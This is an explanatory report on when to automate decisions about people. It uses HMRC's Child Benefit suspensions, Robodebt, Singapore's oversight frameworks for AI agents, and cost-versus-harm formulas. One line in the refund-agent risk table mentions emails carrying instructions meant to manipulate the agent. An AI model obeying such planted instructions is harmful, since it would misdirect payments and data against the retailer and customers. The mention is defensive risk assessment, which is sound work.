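# Deciding whether a decision should be automated at all

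## What it means to automate a decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person, organisation or transaction that software makes, or largely settles, in place of a human. Lenders use software to approve or refuse loans, employers use it to reject applicants who lack a required qualification, and government departments use it to work out who qualifies for a benefit. These uses are not new, and many need no artificial intelligence. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) describes three ways to produce the rule that the software applies. Programmers can write an existing policy into code. A machine-learning system, which derives its rule from examples, can learn to copy human judgements, such as how teachers mark essays. It can also learn from past outcomes, such as which borrowers repaid, and apply the pattern to new applicants. More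 recently, organisations have begun giving work to AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out several steps with software tools.

Before an organisation asks how to automate a decision well, it can ask whether to automate it at all. People often skip that question, partly because a decision is easy to mistake for a mere prediction.

### From a prediction to a decision

A prediction is a statement about what is probably true, such as that a claimant has moved abroad. A decision is an action the organisation takes, such as stopping that claimant's payment. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the path between the two into steps. A model takes what the organisation knows about a person, X, and produces a score, R(X), which for a yes-or-no outcome is the estimated probability of that outcome. Somebody then picks a cut-off, t, and everyone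 with R(X) > t gets a label such as "high risk". The decision comes after the label, and the score affects the person only through that decision.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.7. Claims that score 0.71 and 0.99 get the same label, and anyone who sees only the label cannot tell them apart. If a manager lowers the cut-off to 0.5, more claims get the label even though the model has not changed. The organisation also chooses what happens once the label is applied. In a hospital, a "high risk of sepsis" label may page a nurse to check the patient, while in a benefits office a similar label may stop someone's income.

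Even a very good prediction may not be enough to decide what to do. If rain is forecast, you take an umbrella because you already know it will keep you dry. But you can predict that a student will drop out without knowing whether extra advising would keep that student enrolled. Raji and colleagues point out that ranking students by their risk of dropping out without help can produce a different list from ranking them by how much help would reduce that risk. They report that graduation rates rose at some sites that used dropout predictions, while the predictions had little or no effect at others.

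Child Benefit in the United Kingdom shows how a label can become a decision with almost no steps in between. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, and claimants generally have to live in the country. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC set out to find claimants who had left. The Home Office, the interior ministry, compared claimants' details with airline passenger data and returned the details of those who appeared to have been away for 12 weeks or more. The length of the apparent absence served as a simple score, with 12 weeks as the cut-off.

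The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not establish residence without further enquiries. Airlines supply passenger details before departure, so a cancelled trip can look like a real one, and someone who flew out but returned by ferry or over the Irish land border could seem to still be abroad. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff therefore searched payroll tax records for signs that a flagged claimant was still working in the UK. That check removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost money. Experienced staff were not available in time for the full rollout, which began in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC now made only a few simple checks, such as whether the claimant had died or was already under enquiry, before suspending the payment and sending a letter asking for proof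 of residence.

By October it had done this to 23,794 claimants. It later confirmed 59% of them, roughly 14,000, as eligible and 38% as ineligible. The rest of the cases were still open in April 2026. According to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, one family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but never went because of a serious illness, and the letter arrived two years later.

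Neither percentage is exact. HMRC began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some ineligible claimants probably got through. It also ended payments to people who never answered the letter, so the 38% may include some who were entitled to the money.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff made each suspension, following guidance. Whether that is right depends on the definition. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts a decision as partly automated once a system gives an officer a score, a summary or the result of a data match, but it excludes software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills,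 also includes data matching. Some laws count only decisions that software takes alone. A practical test is to ask what would have had to happen for the outcome to be different. A data match and a few clerical checks were normally enough for a suspension, so software largely determined the suspensions, although staff made them. The later rulings on eligibility depended more on staff, at least for claimants who replied, because staff had to read and interpret their evidence.

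HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. It brought back the payroll check, added ferry and rail data, and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments. The one-month period changed what HMRC did with a prediction but didn't make the prediction more accurate. A wrongly matched family would now have to deal with some paperwork before it could lose its payments.

### How far a person stays involved

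Organisations can keep people closer to a decision or further from it. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) set out three degrees that many discussions still use, in the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020):

- **Human-in-the-loop:** the system recommends, and nothing happens until a person approves. A doctor may use AI to identify possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition, but the doctor settles on the diagnosis and the treatment.
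- **Human-over-the-loop:** the system acts while a person supervises and can take over. The PDPC's example is satellite navigation, which plans the route while the driver can change it on the way, say because of congestion.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system acts, and no person can override the individual decision. An online shop's software picks products to suggest to each visitor without anyone looking at the suggestions.

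The navigation example is slightly awkward because the driver also steers the car and can ignore the route. A supervisor watching software process thousands of payments has much less control. The PDPC also concedes that the first arrangement is impossible in some settings, such as high-speed financial trading, where nobody can approve each trade.

These labels describe what a person can do, which may be much more than they actually do. The Child Benefit suspensions were nominally human-in-the-loop, because a member of staff had to act each time.

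AI agents complicate the scheme, because an agent may take dozens of actions in the course of one task and a person could approve some of them and not others. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority therefore uses four degrees in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026):

| Degree | When a person must approve |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action |
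| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment; the person can also pause the agent or take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Only when something fails or the stakes are high, for instance before the agent deletes a database or pays out more than a set sum |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never during the task, though someone may audit the actions afterwards |

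*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which the agency cites for this scale, defines five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended. So when a model improves, the organisation still has to decide how much to let it do.

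IMDA also distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions allow it to do. An agent that can search any file on its own initiative but cannot change any has a lot of autonomy but little power to do damage. If it is then allowed to alter files and publish software, its mistakes become far more serious, even though its autonomy is the same.

### Why "should we automate this?" is a separate question

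A system that is accurate, cheap to run and equally reliable for every group of people might still be the wrong thing to use. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan put the question of legitimacy, meaning whether it is morally justifiable to use automated methods at all in a given setting, before other questions about fairness. They give the example of facial analysis, where reducing the gap in error rates between racial groups does not answer the objection that the authorities use the technology for oppression. If anything, a more accurate tool would serve that purpose better. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) warns that if legitimacy required only expertise, accuracy, efficiency and fairness, anyone with a good enough system would acquire undeserved power over other people.

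In other decisions, the difficulty lies in the judgement itself. Officials may have to decide whether someone is a "fit and proper person" to hold a licence, or whether a course of action is in the public interest. A model could learn to match their past answers quite closely without basing its answers on the same considerations. For example, essay-marking software that rewards sophisticated vocabulary may come close to teachers' marks, because better essays tend to use such vocabulary, even though the software never checks whether the argument makes sense.

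The opposite mistake is to reject a system for being mediocre without comparing it with the present process or another realistic alternative, which may be worse. In HMRC's pilot, only 61% of the enquiries ended in a finding of ineligibility, but HMRC's other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error about half the time, and its earlier tax credit enquiries about 40% of the time. HMRC's older methods also tended to miss people who had moved abroad and told no one.

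Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan seem right to reject the argument, sometimes made for automation in general, that software shouldn't be held to a higher standard than humans because humans are also inconsistent and hard to read. Software that decides on benefits or credit usually replaces an office that follows procedures, and seldom one person's hunch. Many such offices have to give reasons and let people correct the file or challenge the result. A fair baseline includes those protections, because a system can make fewer errors than the office did and still make it harder for people to get an error corrected.

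An organisation can also automate a decision without deciding to. At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff agreed to move the payroll check, mainly because of the staffing problem. An internal audit later found that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the change. According to BBC News' *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*, the chair of the Treasury Select Committee called it a "costly error". As far as the record shows, the people at the workshop were working out who could do which task, but their change meant that a data match could cut off a family's payments.

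An organisation can automate different kinds of work to different degrees. Dayos, a software company whose experience IMDA describes, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, with no engineer involved. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Fixed, predictable software is another option, and IMDA notes that it serves some tasks better than an agent would.

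### Errors, harm and the four questions

A false positive is a case that a system flags when it should not, such as the parent who never went to Portugal. A false negative is a case that it should flag but does not, such as a claimant who emigrated years ago and still receives the money. Harm is the loss or suffering that a wrong decision causes, whether to someone's income, health, freedom or peace of mind. Its probability is how likely it is to happen, and its severity is how bad it would be, including how long it would last. The PDPC plots probability against severity in a simple matrix. Reversibility is whether and how fast somebody can undo the wrong decision, and who bears the burden of undoing it.

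That last definition has three parts because a decision can be reversible in one respect and not in another. HMRC backdated the payments it restored, which returned the money but could not undo the weeks of worry about rent. It had finished 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December, so some families waited for months. Claimants also had to do much of the work of undoing the mistake. Those whose flagged trip was to a European Economic Area country, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

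Deciding whether to automate involves four questions. The first is how bad a wrong decision is for the person who receives it. Hardly anyone would judge a clothing shop's system that recommends the wrong jacket by the same standard as a hospital's system that makes the wrong diagnosis. The second is how many people one fault can reach. Moving a single check exposed every claimant whom the travel data wrongly matched. The third is how alike the cases are. The 12-week rule treated an apparent absence as the same sort of event for everybody, including someone from Northern Ireland who flew out of the UK and came home through Ireland. The fourth is who else is affected. The claimants' children also lived with the consequences. A decision can affect much more distant people too. The PDPC gives the example of a stock-picking algorithm so popular that its users all trade in the same direction and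 make the whole market more volatile.

Companies usually consider these questions when making a business case. The PDPC advises them to set their commercial objectives first, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and then weigh these against the risks. If using AI ethically would cost more than the expected benefit, they should consider an alternative without it. The law often lets private firms make bad or even arbitrary decisions, on the theory that they will lose business to competitors as a result, although few people would accept a lender that decided loan applications at random.

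Public bodies need lawful authority as well as a business case. A family that loses its Child Benefit cannot apply to another tax authority the way a rejected borrower can apply to another bank. In Australia, according to the OPC, a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. The law must also name a person, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible for the system's decisions.

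## Comparing savings and accuracy with the expected harm of errors

The simplest way to weigh an automated system's savings against its mistakes is to express both in money and see which is larger. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used this method to choose between a person and a machine for detecting failures. They compared the two using how often each misses a real failure or raises a false alarm, what each kind of mistake costs, and how common failures are.

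For decisions about people, the basic calculation is:

total cost per decision = cost of making the decision + (error rate × average harm per error)

The cost of making the decision is what the organisation spends on staff and software. The part in brackets is the expected harm, and it should include losses to the person who gets the wrong decision as well as the organisation's own. An analyst works out the total for the system and again for the baseline, and automation passes if the system's total is lower. In other words, it passes when the money it saves exceeds the harm it adds. If the system is cheaper than people but makes more mistakes, there is one level of harm at which the two totals are equal:

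break-even harm = (human cost − machine cost) ÷ (machine error rate − human error rate)

Suppose an agency decides 200,000 benefit renewals a year. Officers cost €20 a case and get 4% of cases wrong, while a system would cost €1 a case and get 5% wrong. The system would save the agency €3.8 million a year but make 10,000 mistakes instead of 8,000. The break-even harm is €1,900 per error, which is the saving divided by the 2,000 extra errors. If a wrong decision does €5,000 of harm on average, the system fails the test because its total is €50.2 million (€0.2 million to run and €50.0 million in harm), compared with €44.0 million for the officers (€4.0 million to run and €40.0 million in harm).

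The break-even figure is useful because people only have to agree on whether a wrong renewal costs more or less than €1,900, not on its exact cost. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, does the same calculation with time instead of money, and points out that health economists have long compared treatments this way. If an AI tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

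Lijo applies this to an experiment with management consultants, who worked on a problem that the researchers had picked because GPT-4, then a leading model, handled it badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the answer right. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if each additional wrong answer did less harm than losing about 47 minutes of a consultant's time, which is not much more than the whole task took without it. A wrong recommendation to a client would usually do far more harm than that.

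If the agency's system erred in only 3% of renewals, it would be both cheaper and more accurate, so it would be the better choice however much harm each error did. Its advantage would be €0.2 million to €4.0 million if errors did no harm, and €30.2 million to €44.0 million if each did €5,000 of harm. Anyone who still opposed the system would need other grounds, such as the law or a claimant's right to explain their situation to a person.

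That result depends on the system's mistakes being about as bad as the officers'. Say the officers' 8,000 errors consist of 5,000 people who keep a benefit they no longer qualify for and 3,000 who wrongly lose one, while the more accurate system's 6,000 errors consist of 1,500 overpayments and 4,500 wrongful stops. If an overpayment does €500 of harm and a wrongful stop does €5,000, the officers' errors do €17.5 million of harm and the system's do €23.25 million. The system does more harm despite making fewer mistakes, because more of them are wrongful stops. Sheridan and Parasuraman keep misses and false alarms separate for this reason, and an agency should too. An average also doesn't show whether mistakes happen one at a time or all at once from a common fault.

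### From a failure to a harm

A wrong output does no harm if somebody stops it in time. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, therefore break the expected harm of a decision into three parts:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, for instance by misreading a payslip. A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1, and P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at that level. E[S | H] is the average severity of harm when it occurs. A is the highest of three scores, which rate who has authority over the decision, how hard it is to override, and how slowly anyone would notice a failure. A system can therefore count as highly automated if nobody would spot its mistakes for months, even when a person nominally approves every decision.

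The paper illustrates the formula with a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and a failure that causes harm costs $50,000. With little oversight, 85% of failures go through, and the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application. With human review, only 15% go through and the loss falls to $225, even though the model fails just as often. The lender saves $1.05 million a month in expected losses, so review costing $100,000 a month is easily worth it.

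In the benefits example, the error rate combines the first two parts. If the system gets 5% of renewals wrong but a check stops two in five of those errors before any payment changes, only 3% of renewals reach a claimant with an error, which makes the system more accurate than the officers. The machine cost must then include the cost of the check. HMRC's payroll check on Child Benefit claimants was a check of this kind.

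Srivastava and Sah proved that the formula follows from their assumptions, but did not test it on data. The lender's figures are invented. Their one real case is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after faulty software went live. They assume that the firm could have lost at most about $500 million and that a failure had a 90% chance of causing harm. Working backwards from the actual loss, they get a 98% probability that the deployment would fail. But that probability can't be estimated from a single failure, which could happen to a firm whose deployments fail once in a thousand times as well as to one whose deployments nearly always fail. Their estimate that more oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83% also rests on an assumed probability, so it is best read as an illustration.

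They also assume that P(F) stays the same however much the organisation automates, but concede that this may be false, since a firm that automates heavily might test more or less carefully. To find out how much automation increases harm, they propose collecting more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with low automation, along with figures for how many systems were in use, but they leave that work to others. For now, the decomposition is a good way to ask whether an organisation should spend its next euro on a better model or on catching the model's mistakes, but the organisation has to supply its own numbers.

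### Whether the savings appear

Official guidance tends to leave this calculation to the organisation. The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), a self-assessment guide written with Singapore's regulators, includes the question of whether the expected benefits of implementing an AI system responsibly outweigh the expected costs. It suggests only that organisations "consider whether to conduct a cost-benefit analysis", and gives no formula and no rule about whose costs count. The word "responsibly" does, however, bring the cost of monitoring and oversight into the comparison.

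Those costs can change the answer. If the agency spends €5 million to build a system that lasts five years, that adds €5 to each of the 200,000 annual renewals. If officers also recheck 10,000 decisions a year at €20 each, that adds another €1. The machine cost is now €7 per renewal, and the break-even harm falls from €1,900 to €1,300. An agency with only 20,000 renewals a year would have to add €50 per renewal for development alone, so its system would cost more than the officers even if it made no mistakes. Automation saves the €20 an officer costs only if the agency spends less on officers or gives them other useful work.

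Error rates have to be rechecked after launch. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which a system's reliability drifts, so that the same reported confidence later carries a higher risk of error. An agency that measured a 5% error rate in the first year and then stopped measuring wouldn't know if the rate had risen.

The best measurements of lost savings come from office work and programming, where the output is a document or some code and not a decision about a person. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, gives a formula for the saving when an expert reviews each output and redoes the ones that fall short:

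speed-up = human time ÷ (model time + review time + share rejected × human time)

On the tasks used for this estimate, an expert needed 404 minutes. GPT-5, a 2025 model, needed about 4.5, which is the basis for OpenAI's claim of work "roughly 100x faster". But review took 109 minutes, and the expert's own work was at least as good as the model's 61% of the time. If the expert does the task in those cases, the speed-up is 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404), or 1.12. Letting the model try repeatedly raised it to 1.39. Lijo notes that even if every output were perfect, the speed-up could not exceed 3.6 as long as an expert spent 109 minutes reviewing each one. Newer models will have raised the share of outputs that experts accept, but they can't exceed that limit unless review becomes quicker or someone skips it.

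In *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), a review of the hidden drawbacks of AI in software engineering, programmers also report that checking AI-generated code can take more effort than the AI saved. METR, a research organisation, found that experienced developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. When it followed up late that year, developers who returned from the first study were about 18% faster with AI, but there were only nine of them and METR warned that they may not have been typical. Lijo adds that developers in the first study misjudged their speed-up by about 40 percentage points, so a business case based on staff estimates of time saved could be badly wrong. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that average time savings overstate what an organisation gains when errors slip through review and need fixing later.

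Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how expensive it can be to correct errors. From 2015 the government matched tax records with welfare records to look for overpayments. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that the matching treated people's yearly income as if it had been earned evenly over the year, which officials knew was often wrong. Staff had previously investigated some discrepancies themselves, but the new system sent the recipient a letter, and the government raised a debt if they didn't respond.

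The government set up the Robodebt scheme to save A$4.7 billion, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the prime minister read out the official inquiry's count of A$406 million in savings and A$971 million in costs. The scheme therefore lost about A$565 million, not counting the harm to the people it accused. The costs in the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme include running the scheme, hiring experts to try to fix it and holding inquiries into it, including the commission's own. A forecast that counted only staff time would have missed most of these costs.

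Robodebt is an extreme case, and governments hold royal commissions into failures, so it is weak evidence of how often savings fail to appear. Other projects do save time. In Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency*, the head of the UK's National Audit Office reports that AI tools for removing sensitive details from video and audio have saved police officers a significant amount of time, with a projected saving of more than 11,000 days a month if every force used them. The audit office plans to look again at whether government bodies are getting the benefits they expected from AI.

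### Choosing and measuring the baseline

The officers' 4% error rate matters as much as the system's 5%, but many organisations don't know how often their staff make errors. Caetano and colleagues warn that an organisation may be "in the dark" about the quality of its human decisions unless it deliberately measures it. Costs can be just as unclear. The National Audit Office's *Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity* reports that some UK departments know the total cost of their services but lack a detailed understanding of where costs are high.

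Errors are better measured in benefits offices than in most others. Each year a specialist team at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks a sample of claims. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that 24 in every 100 claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, were wrong. Most of the money overpaid went to people who gave false or incomplete information, so 24% should not be used as the human error rate. DWP counts a mistake as "official error" only if nobody outside government contributed to it. Official error caused overpayments worth 0.4% of all benefit spending and underpayments worth another 0.4% (£1.2 billion).

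Underpayments are the more useful figure for a formula that counts cases, because DWP attributes all of them to official error. It underpaid 2 in 100 Universal Credit claims and 7 in 100 Disability Living Allowance claims. The Disability Living Allowance figure was 3 in 100 two years earlier. So one department's rate can differ more than threefold between benefits and more than double in two years. These aren't quite error rates per decision, because one mistake can keep a claim wrong for years.

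American figures are harder to use. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps poor households buy food. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees it, put its payment error rate for 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026). That is a percentage of dollars, not cases, and it includes applicants' mistakes as well as officials'. A $100 overpayment counts the same as a $100 underpayment. The sample contains only households that receive benefits, so it excludes families that officials wrongly turned away. Some of the recorded causes are programming errors and faulty computer-generated changes, so the rate isn't a purely human baseline.

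Small errors in measuring the error rates can change the break-even harm a lot, because it is the saving per decision divided by the small gap between the two rates. If the officers' true error rate is 4.5% instead of 4%, the gap halves and the break-even harm doubles to €3,800. If the rate is 3%, the break-even harm drops to €950. If the agency audits 1,000 decisions by officers and 1,000 by the system and finds 4% and 5% wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.8 to +2.8 percentage points, so the agency can't be sure which makes more mistakes. With 10,000 audits of each, the break-even harm lies somewhere between about €1,200 and €4,500. An agency that believes an error costs €5,000 could then reject the system with some confidence, but one that believes it costs €2,000 still couldn't tell whether to automate.

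The baseline for comparison can also be an improved version of the present process. Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* reports that UK MPs said reducing official error is largely within the department's own control, so a better-run office is a realistic alternative to an automated one. Another option is to use software to check officers' work instead of replacing them.

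In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated that option. A caseworker makes the decision, a language model looks for discrepancies in the file, and an experienced reviewer checks them before the state pays. A separate statistical model picks the riskiest cases to check first. Under the new federal rules, states will pay part of the cost of benefits if their error rate is 6% or higher, and 27 jurisdictions in his data had rates that high. In the simulation, combining the two models brought 26 of them below 6%. Using the statistical model alone brought 25 below 6%, but typically took about seven times as much reviewer time.

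These results depend heavily on Chohlas-Wood's assumptions that the AI would spot 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its warnings would be right, and that a reviewer would need five minutes to check each one. He says nobody has yet shown that AI can do this reliably for SNAP. The costs also don't include building the tools.

Even so, a third option can change the choice. Imagine that the agency's officers use checking software which raises their cost to €22 a case and cuts their errors to 2%:

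| Average harm per error | Officers | System | Officers with checking software |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | €12.0m | €10.2m | €8.4m |
| €1,900 | €19.2m | €19.2m | €12.0m |
| €5,000 | €44.0m | €50.2m | €24.4m |

At €1,000 per error, the system costs less in total than the officers' present process, but it is still the wrong choice because the assisted officers cost even less. They cost less than the system whenever an error does more than €700 of harm. The agency could also let the system decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to officers, which would be a fourth column. People who compare a new system only with the present process may approve it even though a better option is available.

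### Objections to the sum

The people who save the money are often not the people who suffer the errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation that bears only a share of the harm as counting only that share. If the agency bears a tenth of the €5,000, each error costs it €500. The system then costs the agency €5.2 million and the officers cost it €8.0 million, so automating saves the agency €2.8 million, even though it is a loss of €6.2 million for everyone together. Robodebt also shifted some of the burden onto recipients. As the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* describes, automation left recipients to disprove the debts and made it harder for them to reach a case officer. Recipients were therefore doing, for free, some of the work that the government had stopped paying for.

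Counting all the harm, whoever bears it, corrects the total but doesn't compensate the people who lost out. If an error does only €1,000 of harm, the agency could in theory compensate the system's 2,000 extra victims in full and still have a net gain of €1.8 million. In practice, it can't tell which of the 10,000 claimants it decided wrongly would have got the right decision from an officer. Dividing the €3.8 million saved among all of them would give each €380, and the agency would also have to find those who never complained. After Robodebt, the government refunded or wrote off the debts and paid A$112 million in interest, but according to the minister responsible, the royal commissioner did not think a general compensation scheme was feasible because people had suffered such different harms. A positive total is therefore a much weaker argument for automation when the agency does not intend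 to compensate anyone.

A law can also make an organisation pay for its mistakes. Under the SNAP rules, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of benefits, starting as soon as October 2027. Underpayments count towards the rate, so states will have a financial reason to avoid them. The incentive is imperfect because wrongly refusing a family doesn't raise the rate. Chohlas-Wood also reports that some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme.

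Other critics object to pricing the harm at all. The Robodebt commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them. Its economic chapter leaves out the wider costs to society, which it describes as real but more subjective to measure. It's hard to see what figure would have been right. Lijo handles this sort of problem by reporting the break-even price and letting readers compare it with their own view of the stakes. That works well when the harm is clearly above or below that price. Most people could agree that losing several months' rent money is worse than losing €1,900, without agreeing how much worse.

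This comparison works less well when a few errors are catastrophic and the rest are trivial, because the average harm describes neither kind. If one in a thousand of the agency's extra errors led to a death, the system would save €3.8 million and kill two people each year. Anyone approving it should see the choice stated that way, alongside the calculation. Such harms should also be written down separately because a harm that nobody can price is the easiest to enter as zero. Caetano and colleagues say that estimates of AI risk are very uncertain and that organisations have incentives to underestimate it.

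Rights may limit which options the formula can compare, instead of being one more harm to weigh. Robodebt was unlawful because the government couldn't know from matched data alone that a person owed anything, and it would still have been unlawful if it had saved the full A$4.7 billion. It is therefore sensible to rule out unlawful options first, whatever they would save, and apply the formula only to the rest. The Singapore guide similarly separates its question about costs and benefits from its question about whether using AI fits the organisation's values and society's expectations. Calling every error a violation of rights isn't enough to defeat a lawful scheme, since the officers make 8,000 errors a year too.

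The officers' 8,000 errors are the best reason not to treat refusing to automate as the safe choice. At €5,000 each, they do claimants €40 million of harm a year, which people are used to and no inquiry will ever look into. Human processes can also be slow, and the basic formula leaves delay out. Without counting delay, the system comes out €6.2 million worse than the officers, or €31 per renewal. If the system decides at once and waiting for an officer costs the average claimant more than €31, the system is the better option.

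Whether waiting does that much harm depends on the benefit. Someone whose payments continue until an officer reaches the file may lose nothing by waiting, while someone making a first claim goes without the money every week. Adding checks to make decisions more accurate can lengthen the wait, and Chohlas-Wood warns that extra review could slow approvals and lead to more requests for documents. The agency could also hire more officers. At €20 a case, the €3.8 million it hoped to save would pay for another 190,000 decisions.

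## Rating how likely and how severe the harm is

An organisation that has not yet built a system often has no error rate and no estimate of the harm an error would do, so it cannot calculate the expected harm. It can still rate the harm in words. The PDPC does this with a two-by-two matrix, rating both the probability that a decision will harm the person or organisation it concerns and the severity of that harm as low or high.

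### Singapore's matrix

The PDPC gives the example of an online shop that wants software to recommend food to customers based on their browsing and past purchases, with no staff involved. The possible harm is that a customer sees products that don't meet their perceived needs. The severity is low, because customers still decide whether to buy. The probability may be high or low, depending on how well the software works. The PDPC concludes that the shop can run the system human-out-of-the-loop.

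The PDPC does not say what to do in the other three cells. The reasoning in its example arguably covers both low-severity cells, since the PDPC reached its answer without knowing the probability. For severe harm, it only advises that a person should be able to take control of a safety-critical system, or that the system should be able to shut down safely where human control isn't possible. A lender or a benefits office has to work out the rest. Suade Labs, a company in the PDPC's guide whose software helps banks with financial regulation, chose human-in-the-loop because wrong suggestions could cost its clients a lot and interpreting the results took expert knowledge. That is a sensible choice for severe harm, but it is Suade's choice rather than the PDPC's advice. The PDPC's three degrees of human involvement do not include leaving the decision unautomated.

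The low rating in the food case also depends on what the PDPC counted as harm. Under the original definition, someone who wants sugary drinks and gets them has suffered no harm. In IMDA's *Annex C* version, the software keeps promoting sugary drinks to one group of customers, and the shop may have to adjust it when public concern about diabetes grows after the launch. An assessor should therefore write down which harms the rating covers, and revisit the list.

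In a footnote, the PDPC adds three factors that organisations may consider: whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it is reversible and the person can obtain recourse, and whether a human can feasibly or meaningfully take part. The last factor is easy to misuse. Nobody can approve each movement of a driverless car, but that doesn't make a crash less severe. If the harm is severe enough to need a human check and no human can do it, that is a reason to hesitate about automating.

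### An agent that issues refunds

For AI agents, IMDA replaces the bare labels with lists of what makes harm worse and what makes it more likely. Version 1.5 of its framework, from May 2026, has five factors on each list. Imagine a retailer whose agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, decides whether to give a refund and sends the money:

| Rating | Factor | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
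| Impact | Tolerance for error | Low, because every mistake costs somebody money |
| Impact | Sensitive data | It sees names, addresses and purchases; the risk grows if it remembers them between conversations |
| Impact | Access to external systems | It connects to a payment company, where it could leak data or cause disruption |
| Impact | Scope of actions | It can pay out money as well as read records |
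| Impact | Reversibility | The retailer can pay a wrongly refused customer later, but may never recover money from a fraudster |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Higher if the agent uses its own judgement than if it follows a set procedure |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Low for an unopened item returned within 30 days, high for a dispute over a damaged sofa |
| Likelihood | Access to external systems | High, because a stranger's email may contain instructions meant to manipulate the agent |
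| Likelihood | Outside supplier | Higher if a vendor runs the agent and the retailer cannot see how it works |
| Likelihood | System complexity | Higher if the agent works alongside other agents |

IMDA illustrates the last factor with two agents. A support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent blocks refunds above a threshold to protect revenue. Even if both agents worked as designed, a customer whom the first had promised €300 would get nothing.

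IMDA gives no weights for combining the factors, so two careful teams could reach different ratings. The lists are more useful for changing the design than for rating it. For instance, the retailer might let fixed-rule software refund unopened items within 30 days. The agent could handle the remaining requests up to €50, and staff could approve anything larger. IMDA prefers limits built into the system to written instructions, so the €50 cap belongs in the payment software, where the agent cannot exceed it.

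The cap makes a wrong payment much less serious, but it doesn't help a customer if the agent wrongly refuses them €900 for a broken sofa. The retailer should rate refusals separately, and perhaps have staff check the large ones too. Some risk will still remain, and IMDA leaves each organisation to judge whether it is tolerable.

### Estimating severity

The same mistake can harm some people far more than others. Suppose that of every 100 people who wrongly lose a benefit, 95 get it back quickly and suffer €200 of harm each, while five lose their homes and suffer €40,000 each. The average harm is €2,190. If an agency counts anything above €10,000 as severe, it would rate this mistake as severe based on the worst case but not on the average.

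Either figure can be right, provided the probability refers to the same event. If 5% of decisions wrongly stop a benefit, then 5% is the right probability for the average harm of €2,190. Only 0.25% of decisions lead to the €40,000 harm, so an assessor who pairs €40,000 with 5% will overstate the expected harm about eighteenfold. The UK's National Risk Register, a government list of threats such as floods, avoids this mistake by giving the likelihood and impact of the same reasonable worst-case scenario, as *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes. For automated decisions, a reasonable worst case is probably the better choice for the matrix, because the expected-harm calculation already uses the average.

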